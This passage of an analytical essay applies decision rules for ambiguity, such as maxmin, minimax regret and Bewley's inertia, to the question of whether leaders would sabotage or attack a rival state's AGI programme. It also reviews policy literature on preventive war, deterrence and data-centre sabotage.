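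If the leader's φ squares the expected loss, the leader might give about 23 per cent of the weight to the highest estimate and 77 per cent to the lowest, so that the average equals the best guess of 10 per cent. Waiting has an expected loss of 40 under the highest estimate and 1 under the lowest. The weighted average of their squares, 1,600 and 1, is 370, and taking the square root gives 19.2 in the original units. Acting loses only 15, so this leader also acts.

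The weights matter a good deal. If estimates of 5 and 15 per cent each had half the weight, the average would still be 10, but the figure for waiting would fall to 11.2 and the leader would wait. A maxmin leader who could not fully rule out an estimate of 40 per cent would still act.

Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate a person's beliefs from their feelings about not knowing, because the maxmin rule mixes the two. When a maxmin leader acts on a range of 1 to 40 per cent, an observer cannot tell whether the evidence is that poor or the leader is keeping implausible figures in the range out of caution. If the range contains only what the evidence supports, the maxmin rule is the extreme case of their model, in which ambiguity aversion is infinite. In the example, the leader relies on the best guess if the exponent is 1 instead of the square. Acting becomes more attractive than waiting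 at an exponent just below 1.5, and the figure for waiting climbs towards 40 as the exponent grows.

### Avoiding regret

Savage also proposed a rule that, in its original version, needs no probabilities. It defines regret as how much worse an option turns out than the best choice the leader could have made. The leader finds the largest regret each option could lead to and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. If the threat is real, a leader who waited loses 100 and could have lost 15, a regret of 85. If the threat is not real, a leader who acted has wasted 15, a regret of 15. The leader therefore acts, because 15 is less than 85.

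A version that uses the range of probabilities compares expected losses instead:

regret of option a = max [L(a, p) − the lowest expected loss available at p], with the maximum taken over every p in the range.

Waiting has its largest regret, 25, when p is 40 per cent, because it loses 40 and acting would have lost 15. Acting has its largest regret, 14, when p is 1 per cent, because it loses 15 and waiting would have lost 1. Acting has the smaller maximum regret, so the leader acts under this rule too. Gilboa and Schmeidler warn against confusing this rule with their maxmin rule, which depends on the size of the worst loss and not on what the alternative would have lost.

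### Keeping to the default

Truman Bewley arrived at a different theory of ambiguity in 1986, the year of Gilboa and Schmeidler's working paper. He had been trying to explain rigid wages and layoffs with the usual tools, risk aversion and private information, and turned to Knight out of what he calls "exasperation and defeat". He gave up the assumption that a person can rank any two options. In his theory, one option is better than another only if it does better under every probability in the range, and a person stays with the default unless something better in this sense comes along:

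leave the default d for option a only if L(a, p) < L(d, p) for every p in the range.

If the default is to wait, the leader acts only if acting would lose less than waiting even when p is 1 per cent. At that probability, waiting loses 1 and acting loses 15, so the leader waits. At 40 per cent, waiting is much worse than acting. Neither option is better throughout the range, so the leader follows the default without concluding that it is better.

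Under this inertia rule, people would give up much less to escape a danger than they would demand to accept it. A leader who already lives with the threat would give up less than 1 unit to end it, while a leader who is safe from it would want more than 40 units to take it on. For a leader with a single best guess, both amounts are 10. Bewley used such gaps to explain why so few people buy or sell insurance against events with vague odds. He noted that people who follow the maxmin rule would be very apt to buy it. The sabotage operation is in effect an insurance policy with a premium of 15 units. The inertia rule predicts that the leader will decline it and the maxmin rule predicts that the leader will buy it, although both describe a dislike of ambiguity.

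The inertia rule can also favour attack, because in Bewley's theory a new option competes with whatever the person already planned to do. Suppose the leader ordered the sabotage last month for next week, and an aide now proposes calling it off. The leader cancels only if waiting is better under every probability in the range. At 40 per cent, waiting loses 40 and sabotage loses 15, so the attack goes ahead. The same leader with the same evidence would have refused to order the sabotage if the aide had first suggested it that morning.

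Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. The assumption is easiest to defend when the new option comes as a surprise. He gives the example of a borrower who ignores a small chance of being offered insurance against a fall in income. When the offer comes, the borrower has no clear reason to accept it, given the debt already taken on. But the borrower would have been better off under every probability in the range by borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy a little insurance if it became available. Similarly, a leader who has had years to think about a rival's AGI programme has a weaker excuse for inertia than one who learns of it overnight.

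*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two theories by using one set of probabilities for both. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. In the example, neither waiting nor acting is objectively rational, but acting is subjectively rational. The maxmin leader has a reason to attack, but that reason would not persuade an adviser who is confident the chance is 1 per cent.

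### When acting is ambiguous too

Sabotage might provoke retaliation or war. Suppose that acting carries a chance of escalation, q, which costs a further 200 units. Estimates of q run from 1 to 20 per cent, with a best guess of 5 per cent. Then

loss from acting = 15 + 200 × q

which lies between 17 and 55, or 25 on the best guess. The loss from waiting stays as it was. For the smooth rule, the weights again fall on the two ends of the range and average to the best guess. For regret, p and q can vary separately. The first number in each pair is the figure for waiting and the second is the figure for acting.

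| Rule | No escalation | Possible escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | 10 / 15: wait | 10 / 25: wait |
| Maxmin | 40 / 15: act | 40 / 55: wait |
| Weighted, half on the worst case | 20.5 / 15: act | 20.5 / 36: wait |
| Smooth, squared losses | 19.2 / 15: act | 19.2 / 29.4: wait |
| Minimax regret | 25 / 14: act | 23 / 54: wait |
| Inertia, waiting is the default | wait | wait |
| Inertia, attack is the default | act | act |

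Without escalation, ambiguity aversion pushes the leader towards an attack that the best guess does not justify, unless the leader follows the inertia rule. The most a leader would give up to end the threat for certain varies widely by rule. It is less than 1 unit under the inertia rule when the default is to wait, 10 under the best guess, 19.2 under the smooth rule, 20.5 under regret or equal weighting, and 40 under maxmin.

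Once escalation is possible, every leader waits except the one who has already ordered the attack. Waiting is better under the weighted rule whatever weight the worst case gets, and under the smooth rule however high the exponent is, so the result does not depend on assuming a moderate degree of pessimism.

Ambiguity aversion can also restrain a leader who would otherwise strike. Suppose the ranges stay the same but the best guess about the threat is 30 per cent. A leader who relies on best guesses compares a loss of 30 from waiting with 25 from attacking, and attacks. A maxmin leader still compares 40 with 55 and waits, as does a leader who minimises regret. The leader who squares expected losses attacks, at 34.5 against 29.4, because the higher best guess enters into that rule.

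Better intelligence can favour either attacking or waiting. Suppose the best guess for the threat is again 10 per cent, and analysts narrow the range for escalation to between 1 and 10 per cent, with the best guess still at 5. The worst case for acting drops from 55 to 35, below the 40 for waiting, so the maxmin leader now attacks. The best estimates of the threat and of escalation are unchanged, so this leader attacks only because the consequences are less uncertain. The smooth and regret leaders would still wait, with waiting at 19.2 against 26.6 for attacking under the smooth rule, and 23 against 34 under the regret rule.

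Ambiguity aversion alone therefore predicts neither delay nor attack. The prediction also depends on which option looks more ambiguous, how bad that option's worst case is, and what happens if the leader decides nothing. Claims that unknown odds make leaders cautious or aggressive depend on assumptions about these factors.

### A parallel in climate policy

Economists have used the same rules to study how fast governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions. In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) argue that climate change involves ambiguity rather than risk, because nobody can readily express the uncertainty in probabilities. In *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Heal and Millner (2015) attribute this partly to climate change being an "out-of-sample" problem. The world has not yet warmed much, so past data are a weak test of models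 that predict the effects of rapid further increases in greenhouse gases. Researchers have many models with roughly plausible assumptions and no confident way to choose among them. AGI forecasters have the same difficulty, but no equivalent of atmospheric physics to narrow the choice.

Millner, Dietz and Heal applied the smooth rule to this problem in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010). They found that, in general, greater ambiguity aversion may lead to larger or smaller emission cuts, depending on the details of the model, which agrees with the sabotage example. They then added scientific ambiguity to DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, and valued several preset policies for cutting emissions. In this case, the value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, in some plausible cases by a very large amount. In the published version, *Scientific ambiguity and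 climate policy* (2013), they concluded that ambiguity aversion seems likely to provide another argument for strong cuts.

This argument for cutting emissions does not carry over directly to sabotaging a rival's AGI project. The DICE result resembles the example without escalation, because the ambiguity that matters is about the threat, and cutting emissions reduces the world's exposure to it. Emission cuts do not provoke retaliation, and a government can tighten or relax them as evidence comes in. An attack on a rival's data centres may provoke retaliation and cannot be undone, and its consequences may be as unclear as the original threat. To use the climate argument for preventive action, one would have to show that waiting is more ambiguous than attacking, or at least has a worse worst case.

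### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

A leader might reasonably ask whether to follow any of these rules or just act on a best guess. Al-Najjar and Weinstein disputed the view that ambiguity aversion is rational in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), and published their case the following year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They use a test proposed by Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision that adds no new information. Some of Ellsberg's respondents had passed something like this test when they kept to their choices on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that test was too easy, because nobody had shown the respondents what such preferences imply when one decision follows another.

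Their main example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may pay 3 units for a bet that wins 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. The person then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the person bets on black or red, again for a prize of 10.

- Without the fee, a maxmin person bets on black, because its chance is exactly one third. This plan is worth 3.33.
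- With the fee, the same person plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a chance of exactly two thirds. This plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, so the person pays.

If the ball is not yellow, the yellow prize can no longer be won and the fee is gone, so the person who paid faces the same choice, with the same information, as the person who did not. Yet one bets on red and the other on black. Money that cannot be recovered has changed the decision, a mistake that economics teachers work hard to train students out of.

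The person in this example sticks to a plan made in advance, but someone who reconsiders runs into a different problem. The chance of black was exactly one third before the person learned that the ball is not yellow. Now the person has to allow for a chance of black anywhere from one third to certainty, and a chance of red anywhere from zero to two thirds. The worst case is now better for black than for red, so the person abandons the plan to bet on red. Someone who foresees this change of mind would rather not hear the news, and might pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd because the usual reason for taking ambiguity seriously is a lack of reliable information.

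Leaders often receive partial information. They might learn from an intelligence report that a rival has solved one technical problem, and then find it harder to judge how likely the whole programme is to succeed. A leader who expected such a report to upset a carefully made plan would have the same motive to leave it unread.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, disputes what these examples prove. A theorist would like three things: a fully general account of attitudes to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people are willing to carry out when the time comes. Savage's theory secures the second and third through the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's respondents violated. Anyone who allows for ambiguity aversion has to relax one of the three. In Siniscalchi's view, the person who refuses the news about the yellow ball values the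 information but values being committed to the better plan more. He treats the embarrassment that Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people to feel as a matter of their own taste, which others need not share.

Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to change plans without foreseeing the change, since a person who does so can end up worse off in every case than if they had chosen another available option. He also shares some of the critics' unease about letting past costs count. Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the argument about commitment. They argue that a smoker may sensibly flush away the cigarettes because reasoning cannot remove the craving. But people construct their own ways of thinking about uncertainty, and a person who finds that theirs leads to avoiding information can change it.

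Sujoy Mukerji, one of the three economists who developed the smooth model, replied in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of the criticisms do not apply to newer models. He also thought urns were a poor place to look for reasons sensible people might want to take ambiguity into account. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had claimed that their argument also covered the smooth model. They had excluded Bewley's theory and minimax regret, so the dispute does not cover a leader who keeps to the default or tries to limit regret.

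The critics conceded in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler had exposed real weaknesses in the standard approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. A leader faces this difficulty with AGI, because Savage's axioms require the leader's choices to fit some probability but do not indicate whether it should be 1 per cent or 40. Two leaders could pick those figures arbitrarily, make opposite decisions about an attack, and both satisfy the axioms. The charge of inconsistency is still serious for the maxmin rule, since a government that lets past spending influence its decisions or avoids its own intelligence reports will make mistakes. But that charge does not show that a leader's best guess at the probability deserves much trust.

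Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people avoid the unknown urn because, outside the laboratory, unclear odds are often a sign that somebody could have rigged them. On their account, people bring this sensible suspicion into experiments where it does not apply. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that ambiguity aversion is rational against an opponent who can manipulate the odds. A rival state is such an opponent. It can conceal how far its AGI programme has advanced, which gives a leader reason to fear that the threat is worse than the evidence suggests. It can also prepare its retaliation in secret, which gives the leader reason to fear the same about the consequences of an attack.

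## The argument that ambiguity leads leaders to wait

People who expect leaders to hold back from attacking a rival's AGI programme usually have in mind a leader who does nothing by default and who finds the results of an attack at least as unclear as the threat. Their argument has four steps:

1. Leaders have no concrete evidence or experience of AGI.
2. They want strong evidence before taking costly, irreversible action, above all against a rival with nuclear weapons.
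3. They cannot tell whether an attack would work or where it would lead.
4. They therefore wait, or choose cheaper steps.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or deny them to a rival. After working through three scenarios, they concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

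In their account, the pressure to attack depends on the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their description of leaders who might "roll the iron dice". Such leaders believe that AGI will put them irrevocably at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they can prevent this by force without starting a general war that could end the same way.

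Ambiguity makes both beliefs hard to hold, and this is the main argument for restraint. But leaders can attack without firm beliefs. In the earlier example without escalation, the maxmin leader ordered sabotage even though the best-guess probability of the threat was only 10 per cent.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but give further reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. A state could bomb the data centres instead, but the two leading countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons.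 Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

### Four causes of delay that look alike

Suppose a leader reads alarming intelligence about a rival's AGI programme and does nothing. At least four different causes could explain this.

- **Aversion to the ambiguity of acting.** The leader takes the threat seriously but is more worried about the unknown consequences of an attack.
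- **Inertia.** No option is better than the default under every probability in the range, so the leader keeps to the default.
- **Omission bias.** The leader judges harm that results from action to be worse than the same harm from inaction.
- **Disbelief.** The leader thinks that AGI is not coming, or that it will not matter much.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), a study of omission bias, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could itself kill some children. Anyone who cared only about a child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, yet many people refused vaccines that were much safer than the disease.

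Ritov and Baron also varied what people knew. In one version, only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, and no test could show whether a child belonged to it. The overall chance of death was the same as before, but people became even more reluctant to vaccinate. They did not become more reluctant when the risk group concerned deaths from the disease instead.

If leaders react in this way, missing information about an attack will matter more to them than missing information about the threat. The maxmin rule has no such asymmetry, because it assumes the worst case for both attacking and waiting. Omission bias could therefore lead them to wait even where the rule favours neither option. But the evidence for the bias is disputed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) criticised the design of such vaccination studies and found little sign of the bias in their own. A leader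 deciding whether to attack also differs from a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, because most of the people the attack killed would be foreigners.

Disbelief differs from the other three because a leader who disbelieves sees no ambiguity about AGI and has in effect put the probability of a threat close to zero. Rendall and colleagues describe policymakers of this kind, who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Their delay is easy to mistake for caution. Such people were evidently common until recently. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes policymakers who rolled their eyes at advanced AI and strategists who laughed at the people predicting it.

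A more considered judgement can also lead leaders to wait. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that war between great powers is so competitive and so hard to win decisively that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. Policymakers who agree have less reason to fear a rival's head start, and therefore less reason to attack, even if they are quite sure that AGI is coming.

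### What would tell the causes apart

The four causes would lead to different behaviour if the leader's situation changed. The table compares three changes. In the first, analysts agree on all the odds, which favour attacking. In the second, an ally announces that it will attack the rival's programme unless the leader objects. In the third, strong evidence arrives that AGI is close and would be decisive, but the consequences of an attack remain just as unclear.

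| Cause of delay | All the odds become known | An ally will attack unless the leader objects | Strong evidence of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of acting | attacks | objects | may still wait |
| Inertia | attacks | lets it happen | may still wait |
| Omission bias | may still wait | lets it happen | may still wait |
| Disbelief | attacks | objects, seeing no point in it | takes the threat seriously for the first time |

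Of the causes discussed here, only omission bias can persist even when the odds are fully known. The ally's offer to carry out the attack distinguishes a leader who fears the consequences from one who only wants to avoid ordering it, because the consequences are much the same whoever drops the bombs. Ritov and Baron tested a similar distinction in a later experiment, *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), which included cases where doing nothing would bring about a change. People still preferred to do nothing, which suggests they were avoiding action more than change.

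Researchers can't run such tests on a head of government, but records of deliberations provide fairly similar evidence. A leader who keeps asking about retaliation is probably worried about the ambiguity of acting, while one who never calls a meeting probably doesn't believe in the threat. Leaders' own explanations are less useful, because it is less embarrassing to say afterwards that they lacked sufficient evidence than to admit they dismissed the threat as science fiction.

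### Whether leaders ought to wait

The argument so far has been a prediction about what leaders will do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case about what governments should do. They write about the risk that AI destroys humanity and about costly restrictions on AI development, but much of their reasoning also applies to a rival's AGI.

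Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but human extinction by AI has no past cases and no close parallels. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what AI will do. The third is to rely on forecasters' personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a good record on ordinary questions makes forecasters reliable on this one, because such rare events give them almost no chance to test and correct their estimates.

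They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a disputed guess is not such a reason. Governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. This standard is close to the inertia rule. A preventive attack clearly fails it, because it does great harm if there was never a threat.

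Savage would reply that a leader who refuses to act because the probability estimate is unreliable still behaves as if the probability were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification partly answers this. They argue that an unreliable estimate does not entitle the government to impose large burdens, and they do not claim that the risk is small.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, so governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The dilemma is a better argument for early safeguards than for early attacks, because a government can repeal a premature regulation but cannot take back an air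 strike.

For a leader who fears a decisive advantage, though, waiting too long may also be irreversible. Take the leader from the earlier example whose best guess was a 30 per cent chance of domination and who expected to lose 25 units by attacking or 30 by waiting. Suppose that, if the threat is real, there is a chance *t* that clear evidence of it will arrive in time, and that a later attack would cost the same and work equally well. The leader can now wait and attack only if the evidence appears:

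loss from waiting for evidence = 0.3 × [25*t* + 100 × (1 − *t*)] = 30 − 22.5*t*

This is less than 25 whenever *t* is above about 22 per cent. Even a leader with no dislike of ambiguity should therefore wait if they see a one-in-four chance of a timely warning. But *t* is ambiguous too. A leader who judges by the worst case and thinks the evidence may never come in time gives that chance no value.

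### Premise 1: no evidence or experience

*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025) claims that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether humans could control it. This is still broadly right about AGI's ultimate effects, but less convincing as a description of how little information leaders have. Rendall and colleagues report that expected arrival dates have quickly moved earlier, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few thinking it is already here. They also suggest that the AI agents now helping to engineer new AI may be an early stage of the self-reinforcing progress known as an "intelligence explosion".

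Officials have also been warned about extreme threats from AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that would completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Officials may not have believed the warning, but because they heard it, simple ignorance is unlikely to explain delay.

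The premise holds better for decisive advantage than for AI progress. Leaders can watch models improve, but no state has ever used AGI to dominate another. They will therefore see more evidence of progress, but it may not settle whether AGI would give a state the decisive advantage that would justify an attack.

### Premise 2: a high standard of evidence

Governments seem to want to know what has happened before they respond to it. For example, in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need. A preventive attack requires evidence about something that has not happened yet, which is harder to get.

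Rendall and colleagues weaken this premise. They say the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a state might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. But the crisis also partly supports the premise. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike even though the United States had photographs of the missiles, and a leader is unlikely to have such clear evidence of AGI.

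Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable, the perceived inevitability of conflict, is a bigger problem for this argument. A leader who is certain that conflict with the rival will come anyway may see an early attack as only a choice of when to fight. That leader could need quite little evidence about AGI to attack, because AGI would affect only the timing.

### Premise 3: unknown results

This premise has the strongest support. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, and that its abilities are hard to measure precisely. An attacker could destroy a data centre without knowing whether the rival had copied the model elsewhere.

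The earlier example assumed that sabotage costing 15 units would end the threat for good. Suppose instead that it works with probability *s*, and leave out escalation:

loss from acting = 15 + 100 × p × (1 − *s*)

When *p* is 40 per cent, attacking is better than waiting only if *s* is above 37.5 per cent. A maxmin leader who knew that sabotage worked half the time would attack, because the expected loss would be 35 from attacking and 40 from waiting. If analysts could say only that sabotage worked between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, the same leader would assume 10 per cent. The expected loss from attacking would then be 51, so the leader would wait. Doubt about whether an attack would work can therefore lead this leader to wait, even with no risk of retaliation.

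A rival can add to this doubt. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres, so that progress towards AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Leaders would be less tempted to attack if an attack took more resources and had less effect. Keeping the sites' locations secret would probably have a similar effect, though it would also make it harder for others to judge how far the programme had advanced.

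The premise is weaker for covert action. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller points out that a large military strike would be obvious but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain hidden. Threats of retaliation deter poorly when the victim can't tell whom to punish. A leader who fears the unknown consequences of bombing a data centre may worry much less about corrupting the software inside it. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate covers war and military attack, so it gives little reassurance about sabotage.

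### Premise 4: waiting or cheaper steps

"Waiting" can include a lot of activity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They want to avoid disaster and keep options open however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of sabotage. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges leaders to find practical steps they can take today, whether they expect much or little from AI.

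Suppose such a programme costs 3 units and would cut the loss caused by a rival's domination from 100 to 60. The expected loss with the programme is then 3 + 60 × p.

| Chance of domination | Loss from doing nothing | Loss with the resilience programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.6 |
| 10% (best guess) | 10 | 9 |
| 40% | 40 | 27 |

A leader who relies on the best guess buys the programme, and so does a maxmin leader who has decided not to attack. A leader who follows the inertia rule does not, because the programme is a waste if the chance is only 1 per cent. A leader who does not believe in AGI also sees no reason to buy it. The fourth premise therefore combines two kinds of behaviour that usually have different causes. A government that avoids attacking but spends heavily on resilience is probably responding to ambiguity, while one that neither attacks nor spends heavily on resilience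 may not believe in the threat.

Cheaper steps can also alarm the other side. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one actor considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to others. Hardened data centres might protect a programme from attack, but a nervous rival could see them as preparation for a sprint towards AGI.

### Kreps: ambiguity as the main danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a longer period is worse. Her reasoning starts from the "security dilemma", as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it. When one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and responds in kind. Each side then begins to fear facing a stronger enemy later, and striking sooner can start to look rational.

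Kreps thinks AI makes this worse. An adversary can count nuclear missiles, but progress in AI is embedded in data, code and private computing clusters. Companies lead much of the work, so a firm's misstep could start a crisis that no government wanted. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AGI to arrive faster and more openly, and hopes it would help leaders predict how a crisis might unfold.

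One reply is that Kreps is mostly describing a different danger. She fears that leaders will misread each other and go to war by mistake, whereas the argument for restraint is that they will not deliberately launch a preventive attack. Both could be right, as they arguably were in her own example, when neither superpower launched a preventive attack on the other but several crises came close to war. Survival in that one case is weak evidence that the next ambiguous period would end safely.

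Her mechanism also depends on which worst case the leader considers. A leader who assumes the worst only about a rival's intentions has a reason to strike, but one who also assumes the worst about retaliation may hold back. Kreps gives no particular reason why leaders in a crisis would consider one and neglect the other, though time pressure might have that effect.

Her remedy is harder to defend. She assumes that states will be open enough for governments to see how well a rival's models perform and how much computing power they use. She admits that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress loses out if the other hides its own. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that competition is already tempting companies to cut corners on safety, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear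 deterrent. If he is right, speeding up the race would probably not make it more open.

The two also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than humans, unless people make significant efforts to prevent it. A short period would mean fewer years of the ambiguous competition that Kreps fears, but also less time for governments to learn to interpret the evidence.

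Clearer information can make leaders more or less likely to attack, depending on what it shows. According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clear evidence for these beliefs would make an attack more tempting, while clear evidence that armed forces would absorb AI slowly would make it less so. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a trap for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but he doesn't conclude that they should keep quiet.

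### When disbelief ends

Leaders who hold back because they don't believe in AGI will do so only until they change their minds. Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. A leader who had dismissed AGI for years might then have to consider an attack within weeks, with no resilience programme in place and no experience of judging the evidence. Rendall and colleagues add that the complacency that discourages states from attacking also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

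How suddenly disbelief would end depends on how quickly the technology advances. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says China would probably be able to notice a rapid American advance and respond if it took months or years. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, though the paper says this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Gradual change gives a sceptical leader several chances to reconsider, but it can also let the leader dismiss each small advance in turn.

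Defenders of the restraint argument can reply that evidence about the threat does not resolve the ambiguity about an attack. The former sceptic would still not know whether sabotage would work or whether the rival would retaliate, and would now have a reason to care. James Fearon argues that even AGI could not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or block every missile. Leaders who share that view can believe in AGI and still think their own deterrent protects them adequately. Mueller answers that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts, because a leader who wrongly expects a disarming strike has the same motive to prevent it as one who is right.

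The reply also works less well for a state that already has AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one, and differences in ambiguity may be part of the reason. The leader of a state with a monopoly would know from experience what AGI can do, so the first premise would no longer hold. That leader might also expect AGI to help plan the attack and limit retaliation, which would weaken the third premise.

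## The argument that ambiguity leads leaders to act on the worst case

Leaders could draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence, in four steps:

1. A rival's decisive advantage would be intolerable and permanent.
2. Nobody can show that its probability is negligible.
3. By the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.
4. The leader should therefore act now.

Writers on AI seldom recommend this reasoning and more often predict that governments will adopt it once a rival seems close to superintelligence. The best-known prediction is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage, from covert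 operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. They argue that if every state expects sabotage, none will dare to seek dominance. MAIM is a form of deterrence, so it works best when nobody has to carry out the threat.

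The argument needs hardly any probabilities. Other states may not survive if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, or if it keeps control and the system is powerful. In both cases they have a reason to disable the project before it is complete. But sabotage would risk a war for nothing if the system turned out not to be very powerful, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### Why a rival might strike first

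In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar prediction while arguing against an American race to superintelligence. They grant the assumptions of the race's advocates that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if it defeated nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia would see an American project as an existential threat.

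All-out war would threaten the rival's existence too, so it would look for a smaller option. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so its retaliation would be uncertain, whereas losing the race would leave the rival permanently insecure. Katzke and Futerman add that having a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

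They see three ways for an American project to avoid this danger, and each weakens the case for racing. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might believe it could still win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

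This is a strong criticism of racing but weak evidence that ambiguity provokes attacks, because Katzke and Futerman assume leaders already know that superintelligence would be decisive. Their attacker doesn't know how the victim would retaliate, and in their account that doubt makes an attack more attractive, whereas a pessimist would take it as a reason to hold back.

### Where the four steps are weakest

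The argument's first step depends on how long an advantage would last. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than its rivals, who would not trust any promise about how it would use them. It could gain this lead quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive unevenly across fields. Because discoveries need testing and products need manufacturing, he thinks no single moment will let one state impose its will. Rendall and colleagues also mention that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

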